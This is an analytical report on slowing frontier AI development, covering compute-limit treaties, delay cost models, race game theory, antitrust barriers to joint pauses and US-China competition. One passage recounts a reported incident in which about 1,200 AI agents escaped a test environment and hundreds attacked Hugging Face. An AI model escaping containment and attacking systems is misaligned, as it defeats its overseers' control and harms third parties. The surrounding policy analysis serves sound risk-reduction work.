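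Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres, which countries could declare to each other. Equipment for checking these data centres would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new one. Even with this slowdown, change would feel faster than in any period in history, with the economy roughly doubling every year when growth peaks and only 8 percent of Americans having jobs by 2036–37.

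*AI 2040* puts the chance that something like its plan happens at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did, there would be a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that checking compliance doesn't settle who gains power. Letting Chinese companies catch up makes the deal attractive to Beijing but hard for Washington to accept, while preserving the American lead would have the opposite effect.

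Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would stop much earlier. Their proposed agreement, also led by the United States and China, would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

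The agreement would also ban research into stronger general-purpose AI, because better methods would gradually make the limits useless. The computing power needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, a training run at the limit would, after four years, match one that needed 81 times as much computing power at the start. After ten years, it would match one that needed 59,000 times as much. The researchers dislike restricting science but see no other way to make the halt last.

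They want to be able to maintain the halt for decades, because they think alignment is probably very difficult and don't trust early AI systems to solve it. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Possible conditions for lifting the halt include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and expert consensus that the methods work. The downsides they accept include lost benefits from AI, losses for industry and the end of America's technological lead.

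Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades, because secret research is much harder to detect than a large data centre. But he thinks a broad coalition could probably hold back dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling chips. Those would be the most valuable years for alignment research anyway, because researchers would solve the easier problems first.

### People who die while waiting

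Delay has a cost if superintelligence would cure diseases and prevent other disasters. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it now gives a longer expected life than never launching it when

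(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 percent. But the formula leaves out the option of waiting until the launch is safer. Someone who dies during a year's delay loses the long life only if an immediate launch would have worked. Ignoring the value of the extra year before launch, waiting therefore improves people's chances if

fall in risk over the year > death rate × (1 − risk now).

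Bostrom's 40 years imply a death rate of 2.5 percent a year. Carlsmith thinks this is too high. He divides about 60 million deaths a year by 8 billion people and gets 0.75 percent. Carlsmith's figure fits a short delay better, because the world's population is fairly young and most people will die much later.

| Risk if launched now | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay (2.5% death rate) | Same, with a 0.75% death rate |
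|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 75% | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |

At a 75 percent risk, almost any useful safety research would justify the delay, but at 10 percent, it depends on how productive the research is. In Bostrom's fuller models, the best choice is usually to wait between a few months and a few years, and to launch immediately when the risk is low. The best wait is short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and when it's very slow, because waiting achieves little.

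These models count only people alive now. Bostrom has said he wouldn't endorse that standpoint all things considered. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Carlsmith considers leaving out future generations a glaring moral omission. If future generations count, the relevant danger of waiting is that something other than AI destroys civilisation first. Carlsmith puts the chance of that at about 0.1 percent a year, so even a small annual reduction in AI risk would outweigh it.

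Waiting could become more dangerous, however. Carlsmith's biggest doubt about a delay of several years is that existing AI might help terrorists make biological weapons before anyone has good defences. He also criticises people who would pause over a 1 percent risk and then demand something like a formal proof of safety before continuing, because waiting has its own risks.

### When faster progress is safer

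Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe ever happening. If a stage of technology carries a 1 percent risk a year, getting through it in five years instead of ten roughly halves the total risk. Richer societies are also willing to give up more consumption for safety, so the risk may rise as technology advances and then fall, in which case faster growth would bring the safer period sooner.

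The argument depends on where the danger comes from. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces, the two economists also consider the risk from experiments with new technology. If doubling the number of experiments a year exactly doubles the annual risk, going faster only brings the same total risk forward. If it more than doubles the annual risk (the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation), going faster adds to the total.

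As an invented example, suppose existing technology adds 1 percentage point of hazard a year, and the experiments needed to finish a stage in one year add 4 points. The table gives the total hazard for the stage at different speeds. In the last column, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard from experiments.

| Length of the stage | Experiment hazard proportional to speed | Experiment hazard rises with the square of speed |
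|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 year | 5 | 5 |
| 2 years | 6 | 4 |
| 4 years | 8 | 5 |

In the middle column, faster is always safer. In the last column, taking two years is safest, because going faster makes the experiments too dangerous and going slower leaves people exposed for too long. Stopping forever is never safest as long as existing technology carries any risk. For this reason, the version of the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high.

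AI development plausibly fits the last column, because developers in a hurry have less time to learn from one system before they build the next, though nobody has measured this. The 2024 result also concerns an acceleration of all technology, including safety technology. A slowdown that holds back frontier AI while alignment research continues could lower the risk even if the experiment hazard is only proportional to speed, as it does in Gan's model. The growth argument is a stronger objection to halting technology in general, or to an AI pause that also stops safety research.

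### Starting again with more chips

If chip production continues during a slowdown, developers will have far more computing power when it ends. On Gan's assumptions, a lab would have four times as many chips after a year's pause and would advance twice as fast as before. Kokotajlo thinks a breakdown of Plan A could leave developers with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they would otherwise have had. Better algorithms could also accumulate, and Bostrom notes that society would have had no chance to adapt to the intermediate systems.

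Plan A proposes that if the deal collapses, the data centres built since it began should be destroyed. Each country would let the others keep the means to destroy its new data centres, which the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. Carlsmith similarly suggests building approved data centres in places vulnerable to attack. Such arrangements might deter cheating, but they could also start a war if one side wrongly suspected the other of it.

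A gradual restart would avoid some of this danger. Carlsmith would keep the limits in place after the slowdown and approve each new level of capability separately, so the stored-up chips would not all become usable on the same day. But this fails if the agreement breaks down, and a long slowdown allows more time for that to happen while the chips accumulate. The problem is smaller for a domestic slowdown of about a year.

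### Who gets to say stop

A government that can halt AI development could use that power against its opponents. Limits on computing power leave relatively little room for this, because they apply equally to every company and auditors can count chips. A risk cap depends on judgement, so a government could pressure assessors to find that a company it disliked was too dangerous. The AI Futures Project, which prefers a risk cap, admits this weakness. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, with less public oversight.

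Carlsmith is less worried about domestic regulation, since governments already have the power to restrict new technologies. The US aviation regulator, for example, certifies aircraft without building them or merging their manufacturers. A slowdown can therefore avoid the concentration of power that would come from putting all AI development into one project.

That separation is harder to maintain between countries. An international body would have to examine an American company's methods to approve its next model, and the US government would assume any Chinese inspectors would pass them on. Countries could avoid this by sharing their methods openly, as in Plan A, or by halting without a way to approve new systems. Otherwise, one country or alliance might become powerful enough to decide for everyone, the outcome Carlsmith fears most. He also thinks the surveillance needed to rule out all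 secret AI research would itself be frightening.

Scher and colleagues reply that unrestricted AI development would concentrate power even more, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. The comparison favours a halt if its inspectors answer to several governments and their authority stays narrow. The argument is less persuasive if one country enforces the halt while keeping advanced AI for itself.

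### A slowdown beside the end of competition

The table compares a coordinated slowdown in which the rivals remain with an end to competition in which the pace stays the same.

| Source of risk | Competition ends, pace unchanged | Coordinated slowdown, rivals remain |
|---|---|---|
| Developers skip precautions because of a rival | Falls sharply | Remains within the permitted pace, unless the rule also covers safety |
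| Capabilities outrun safety research | Falls only if the developer spends more on safety or learns faster | Falls, especially if the extra time comes late and researchers use it well |
| Developers underestimate the danger | Remains, and nobody else may be able to stop them | Falls if the rule binds them, but regulators may make the same mistake |
| Developers ignore harm to others | A single developer has more to lose, but still ignores much of the harm | Falls if the people setting the rule count that harm |
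| Spies steal a model | Fewer targets, but a single project is a more tempting one | More time to improve security before dangerous models exist |
| Existing AI, disease, war and other dangers | About the same | People face them for longer without help from better AI |
| Sudden acceleration | Possible if AI speeds up its own development | Less likely while the limit holds, but worse if it collapses after chips have accumulated |
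| Concentrated power | High if one project remains | Lower with domestic limits, higher if one country enforces a worldwide halt |

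## When rivals hold back without being forced to

A coordinated slowdown usually needs someone to enforce it. In Gan's model, where each lab sets its speed once, a lab that slows down alone achieves little, and every lab would gain by breaking a joint promise to slow down. But real companies watch their rivals, so each might hold back for as long as the others do.

### Two games with the same players

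In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if both held back than if both raced. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

A change in how risky companies believe the race is can turn one game into the other. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that a company values the future at 100 if it wins the race, 40 if its rival wins, 70 if both hold back and neither gets ahead, and 0 if there is a catastrophe. If both race, each wins half the time. Like many companies, it thinks it is a little more careful than its rival, so it puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if it wins, 12 percent if the rival wins and 2 percent if both hold back. The table shows its expected payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles swapped.

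| Low believed risk | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 69 | 35 |
| **Company races** | 90 | 63 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing pays better in both columns, so both race and get 63 instead of 69.

Multiplying every risk by five gives 50, 60 and 10 percent, the figures Carlsmith uses in an example about two countries that could each build superintelligence.

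| High believed risk | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 63 | 16 |
| **Company races** | 50 | 33 |

The company now prefers to hold back if its rival does, because winning isn't worth the extra 40 percentage points of risk. It still prefers to race if the rival races. With these payoffs, the company begins to prefer matching a rival's restraint when it believes that winning the race carries a risk of about 35 percent.

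Carlsmith argues that people shouldn't assume AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. It can even be a game in which the only sensible choice is to hold back. Suppose that when both companies race, each builds a system, and the two systems can fail independently. The chance that neither fails is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, and the payoff from joining the race falls from 33 to 14. Holding back gives 16, so the company would stay out even if its rival raced.

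He doesn't claim that the real incentives are this favourable. A company that sees no danger expects a payoff of 70 whether both race or both hold back, so it gains nothing from an agreement.

### How sure each company has to be of the other

In the second table, the company should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 57 percent likely to do the same. Believing that the rival is worried about AI may not be enough to justify an estimate that high.

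Suppose the company is 70 percent sure that its rival takes the danger seriously. A worried rival has the same problem and may race because it doubts the company. If the company thinks a worried rival would hold back 80 percent of the time, the overall chance that the rival holds back is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent, which is too low, so the company races. Two companies that are both worried about AI can therefore race because neither is sure enough that the other will hold back.

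Common knowledge would remove this doubt. It means everyone believes in the danger, knows that the others believe in it, and knows that the others know this. A public statement by all the chief executives might create common knowledge, but a private conversation between one of them and a safety researcher can't.

But a company can call for restraint while intending to race. In the second table, such a company gets 50 if its rival holds back and 33 if the rival races too, so it benefits if the rival believes its call. A visible sacrifice, such as postponing a training run, is better evidence that a company will hold back. Carlsmith also warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a company that announces that its rivals will surely race gives them a reason to do so.

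More rivals make trust harder. With four companies, each has to rely on three others. If a company gives each rival an independent 80 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all three do is about 51 percent.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

These tables allow only one choice, but real companies can slow down, watch the others and speed up again. The economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can do this. At every moment, each firm picks a speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed). The frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead.

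In the model, there is no risk while AI capability stays at or below a safety threshold, which resembles the edge of Carlsmith's safety range. The threshold rises at a fixed rate, more slowly than a firm's capability does at full speed. When the frontier is above the threshold, both firms face a shared risk of disaster, which can grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's rises.

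Fudenberg and Koh compare two sets of strategies for the firms, racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms go at full speed in every situation. Under pacing, firms that are level race up to the safety threshold and then advance at the same speed as the threshold. If they are somewhat above it, they pause until the threshold catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to draw level. The leader chooses its best response to the racing follower, which may be to pause at once, go a little further first, or never stop.

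### Three levels of danger

An example with invented numbers shows when each profile is an equilibrium. Developing at full speed raises a firm's profits at a rate of 60 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 40 percent, so if both race, both firms' profits grow at 20 percent a year. The safety threshold moves at half of full speed, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

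1. If both firms pace, they advance half as fast and give up half of the 20 percent growth, or 10 points a year. In return they avoid the hazard. Pacing together is worthwhile if the hazard is above 10 percent a year.
2. A leader that paces while its rival races gives up half of its own 60 percent, or 30 points a year. The rival's progress hurts it either way. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 30 percent a year, and it keeps the leader safe only until the rival overtakes it.

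The two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress, α is the effect of a firm's own progress on its profits, and β is the effect of its rival's progress on those profits.

| Hazard in the example | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Equilibrium | Firms that are level on the threshold can't keep pacing for good |
| 10% to 30% a year | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
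| Above 30% a year | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The lower cutoff reflects the firms' own interests. They race at a hazard of 9 percent a year, even though ten years at that rate would bring a 59 percent chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would hold back more readily if they also counted the losses to society.

In the middle region, the firms can sustain pacing without a contract or a regulator. Each paces for as long as the other does, and both race forever if either departs from the plan. But racing is also self-sustaining. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing until its rival draws level and then racing. That difference of under 2 percent is enough to make the leader race if it expects its rival to race regardless. If it expects the rival to catch up and then pace, it does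 better by slowing down.

So fear alone ends the race only above the upper cutoff. In the middle region, each firm also needs a reason to expect the other to pace. Suppose an accident convinces both firms that the hazard is 20 percent a year rather than 5 percent. Pacing is now possible and both would prefer it, but if each still expects the other to race, both will keep racing, and an outside observer might conclude that they learned nothing from the accident.

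The firms also have to pause before the frontier gets too far ahead of safety. If they discount future profits at 25 percent a year and the hazard is 20 percent, the model's formulas imply that two firms that are level with each other will pause for up to about two years while safety catches up. If catching up would take longer, they prefer to keep racing, even under the pacing profile. Safety advances at half of full speed, so it makes up about one year of full-speed progress in those two years. Once the frontier is further ahead than that, the firms will no longer stop voluntarily.

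### Why faster safety progress favours pacing

A firm that paces moves as fast as safety allows, so it gives up less when safety progresses faster. If the threshold in the example rises at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50, the cutoffs fall from 10 and 30 percent to 4 and 12 percent. Firms facing a hazard of 8 percent would no longer have to race and could pace instead.

Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, which works against the first effect. Fudenberg and Koh show that in their model the first effect is at least as strong as the second if each extra step above the threshold adds no more hazard than the one before. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do.

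Other models give more reason to worry about the second effect. In Gan's model, racing labs speed up when they have to do more safety research. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft about races between states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that making a risky technology safer can raise the total risk, because a state that had settled for a weaker, safer version may now deploy the more powerful one. A large enough safety gain does lower the total risk, but the gain has to be larger when the rivals are on fairly good terms, because they were already being careful.

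The difference comes partly from what safety progress does in each model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it lets a careful firm go faster without any risk. In the other two, it mainly makes a careless choice less harmful. Safety research that identifies exactly how far a developer can safely go is probably closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, while research that makes every system slightly less dangerous is closer to the other two.

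### Progress that a rival can't see

A firm's threat to race if its rival speeds up works only if the firm notices the change. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may see the progress months late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it, and each firm sees the other's capabilities only at deployment.

During the lag, a firm can race while its rival still holds back. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing, the firm that cheated has a lead that the rival can't close. The longer the lag, the bigger this lead and the greater the temptation to cheat.

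In the model, with the example's numbers, the longest lag at which pacing can survive is about eight months at a hazard of 12 percent a year and about three and a half years at 20 percent. The limit is longer at the higher hazard because a cheat has more to fear from the race it would start. Pacing can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, but no amount of openness can sustain it if the hazard is below the lower one. Racing remains an equilibrium in all these cases, so openness can make pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

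Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation such as METR that follows research inside the company. The evaluator would have to inform the rival that the company is still holding back, as well as tell the company's own managers whether a model is safe. A regular statement that the company is within an agreed limit might be enough, and it would reveal less than a full account of the company's models.

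In the model, a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until it is deployed. This understates the danger of secret development. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model. A secret race could therefore cause a catastrophe before the rival knew about it.

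### When companies disagree about the danger

Both firms in the model know the hazard and where the safety threshold is, but real companies know neither, and their leaders disagree about them. Fudenberg and Koh don't analyse this situation, but the model's cutoffs suggest what might happen.

Suppose one firm thinks the hazard is 20 percent a year and the other thinks it is 5 percent. The second firm prefers to race even if the first slows down. The first firm expects this and, because 20 percent is below the upper cutoff, races too. If it thought the hazard was 40 percent, it would slow down while it was ahead, and the less worried firm would then overtake it and determine how fast development goes.

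The lowest estimate therefore matters more than the average, and a low estimate is more likely among many companies than among a few. In the December 2024 survey, the least worried quarter of AI researchers put the risk at 1 percent or less. If four companies each drew a leader at random from the researchers surveyed, the chance of at least one coming from that quarter would be 68 percent. Actual company leaders aren't a random sample, and since they chose to build AI, they may well be less worried than the researchers.

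It's also hard to tell whether rivals really disagree about the danger or are being strategic. A company has a reason to exaggerate the danger if it wants its rival to slow down, and to play it down if it wants to keep going. Shared tests could help, since a result that both companies have seen is harder to dispute. They would help less with dangers that appear only in systems nobody has built yet.

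### Would an agreement to pause be legal?

The two firms in the model never sign an agreement, which matters because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm, but condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the reasons for them. An agreement to limit output is the classic example of the second group, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

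Safety might not count as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, so an industry can't defend itself by arguing that competition is too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any deal. But a company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what the federal government decides.

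The legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and calls the pauses, the risk is higher because one company's failed test still stops another's work. A formal agreement between the companies carries the most legal risk.

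Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement exists. Trust also makes a pause more likely to hold in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, and building it carries the same legal risk. Companies can lawfully pace development if each decides alone, but the obvious way to become confident about a rival's plans is to discuss them with that rival.

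Public endorsements have already led to a lawsuit. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports the claim that the four companies coordinated a slowdown and so made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Mathur-Ashton's *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge in California refused to let SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, separate itself from the case. The ruling doesn't decide whether the companies broke the law.

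### Guidance, an exemption or a law

In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver" from antitrust law "for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law together with the Justice Department, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an exemption and new regulations, because the combination could protect them from challengers (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

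People in this debate often mean different things by cooperation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google, but those talks apparently weren't about an agreement to slow down. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

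Officials often cite as a model a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that this could extend to flaws in AI models, incident reports and defences. The statement covers the pace of AI development much less well, because release dates, training investment and capabilities are the kind of competitive information it left out. An evaluator who reported one company's internal progress to another could run into the same problem.

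A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, which its supporters tried to attach to the annual defence bill, has a similar limit. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes it as a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. It would protect a company that warned its rivals about a dangerous model, but apparently not one that promised them it would stop training its own.

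Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department tells them whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many of them would welcome guidance or prompt review letters. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that harmed competition. Guidance can influence courts, but it doesn't stop customers or states from suing. An existing law on joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight.

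Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds. Companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with each other, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. The statute would also solve the problem of trust between American companies, since each would know the others had to stop too.

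## Whether foreign competition would undo a domestic slowdown

A US statute would stop American companies but not Chinese ones. President Trump gave this as his reason for rejecting a slowdown in September 2026. According to TechRadar's feature *Pacing the Frontier*, he told reporters that the United States leads China and that he wants to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins". *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts".

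People who fear loss of control can make the same objection. Suppose American companies lead by six and a half months, and a new law halves their speed while Chinese companies keep their current pace. The Chinese companies would catch up after 13 months. The US government can't inspect them, and it would probably drop its own limits to regain the lead. The race would then resume between two governments instead of a few companies, and the leading developer might be less careful than the one that slowed down. Merging the American companies instead of slowing them would leave the same foreign rival.

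It's less clear that Chinese developers would be more reckless. Anthropic accuses them of releasing near-frontier models without guardrails against misuse, but Anthropic competes with them. The 13 months also depend on Chinese labs keeping their speed if American labs slowed down, an assumption several analysts now dispute.

### How much Chinese progress depends on American progress

In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an analysis of how a US slowdown would affect Chinese AI. It compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. Ways to follow American labs include distillation, reading about techniques they have already proved, stealing secrets, and buying training data a few months late at a much lower price.

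The estimate combines work by two other organisations:

1. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. It goes by public release dates. American companies often keep their best models internal for months, so ChinaTalk's author would add about two months to the lead.
2. IFP estimates that the top US labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, including chips that the Chinese labs rent abroad. Going by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should produce a lead of about 13 months.
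3. IFP then estimates that distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months. This leaves a lead close to the one Epoch observes.

ChinaTalk concludes that China is about 6 to 7 months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. The weakest step in this argument is attributing the difference to following American work, because it relies on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments. Chinese labs might instead be making up the difference by using their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts this because labs with more chips can run more experiments, and Chinese discoveries also spread to American labs.

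A separate estimate in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts China three to six months behind. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. He starts from a smaller gap than ChinaTalk does, but the proportional increase is about the same. 80,000 Hours' account gives a six-and-a-half-month gap and a sixteenfold advantage in computing power, figures so close to IFP's that they probably aren't independent support.

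Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI differ. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* said that China might be closer than Americans thought to matching Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed Washington that spring. But ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that the think tank IAPS doesn't expect a Chinese model at that level until February 2027, a lag of about ten months.

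There is good evidence that distillation works and that Chinese companies do a lot of it. The Hindustan Times article describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Neither figure measures how many months of progress companies gain from the copying.

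### What a slowdown would do to the lead

ChinaTalk distinguishes limits on computing power or research methods from delays in releasing finished models. It expects the limits to shrink the United States' lead significantly but probably not eliminate it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before, so giving up half of the chips would shrink the lead by much less than half.

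IFP's figures allow a rough estimate. If a sixteenfold advantage gives US labs a 13-month lead, each halving of that advantage shortens the lead by a little over three months. Cutting the share of chips that US labs use for capability research from 50 percent to 10 would eventually shorten the lead by about seven and a half months, and cutting it to 5 percent would shorten it by about eleven. This assumes that Chinese labs keep their own research share and can't copy US work. Copying would narrow the remaining lead, though it couldn't by itself put China in front. So a moderate limit seems possible without giving up the lead, but one as strict as the 5 percent in the AI Futures Project's example would use up nearly all of it.

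Delayed releases would affect the lead differently. If copying American models puts Chinese labs six months further ahead than they would otherwise be, and American labs hold each model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between released models might shrink, but the gap between each side's best models, released or not, would stay about the same or grow. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because capabilities keep rising inside the companies. A delay gives testers time to find ways that criminals could misuse a model, but it does little about models that escape or are stolen before release.

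ChinaTalk's scenarios don't include a complete American halt, but its numbers suggest that Chinese labs could then use existing American models to get close to today's frontier in about seven months. Passing it would take them 13 or 14 months of their own progress, or less if the copied models sped up their research. That agrees fairly well with the AI Futures Project's guess that a domestic slowdown could last about a year. In Gan's model, even a year's delay under a common rule removes more than a third of the risk. Foreign competition therefore limits how long the United States can slow down alone, but a slowdown within that limit would still be worth having.

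The estimates are too uncertain for anyone to plan on using every month, and the dependence may not last. American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block distillers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around the new safeguards. Coding is especially hard to protect, because customers need to see a model's code and actions, and Chinese labs can train on those without the reasoning.

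If the blocking works, the American lead should grow. But Chinese labs will then have to learn to advance by themselves, and once they do, an American slowdown would no longer slow them. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has already started. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July to stop distilling other companies' models. A Chinese technology blog paraphrased him as saying that the method could close the gap but would hardly let China overtake. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* notes another reported motive, to avoid angering the White House. The Hindustan Times article says ByteDance is falling behind as a result and can afford to because it has other income.

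### A lead that never feels large enough

Many people in Washington want a longer lead before they consider slowing down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking them how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Without a number, the condition can never be met, and one way to lengthen a lead is to speed up development.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks fear of China persists because people consider its other strengths as well as the gap in months on benchmarks. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. Chinese-born researchers sometimes return home, but of 100 who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. She doubts that talent or electricity could change who leads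 during a slowdown. Her argument is persuasive for a slowdown of a year or so. But an agreement like the AI Futures Project's Plan A would have to last a decade, and in that time China could build its own chip industry.

The size of the measure matters too. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power amounts to a lead of one to two years, and argues that safety rules would shorten that lead too little to matter. That is a good reply to someone who opposes mandatory testing because of China, but a pause could use up the whole lead, so it needs a different defence.

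### Is racing in a country's interest?

Advocates of racing say that a country should want to reach AGI first even if the race is dangerous, because the worst outcome is to hold back while a rival gains the power to dominate everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first accept most of the advocates' assumptions and argue that racing is a bad choice even then.

They think racers underrate the risks because they focus on misaligned AI. Even a perfectly aligned AGI could help a dictator seize power, provoke a rival into a preventive war, or gradually take over decisions that people should have kept. AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence. If it could locate missile submarines, a first strike might look feasible, and every nuclear power would have to react faster to ambiguous warnings. Laws and treaties against such dangers take time to negotiate, and better AI can't shorten that time much.

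They also think countries in the race overestimate what they would gain by winning. A small lead may not be enough to dominate rivals, and a large one is hard to keep when rivals can steal a model or sabotage a data centre. Rapid self-improvement could produce an enormous lead, but no country would win if people lost control of the AI.

The table shows how these arguments change one country's payoffs. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

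| | As advocates of racing see it | Counting the extra risks | Also doubting that the winner can dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns are prisoner's dilemmas. In the last column, racing gains a country nothing if its rival holds back, but it's still better than holding back if the rival races. A country that is at all unsure whether its rival will hold back would therefore still race if it couldn't influence the rival's choice.

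So the argument also depends on the claim that holding back makes the rival more likely to hold back. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that China would hold back if the United States raced. If we take the numbers literally, racing is then worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.4. Holding back is worth more only if it raises the chance of China holding back to at least 47 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to. They add that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, the bottom two rows could change places, and a country might do better to hold back even alone.

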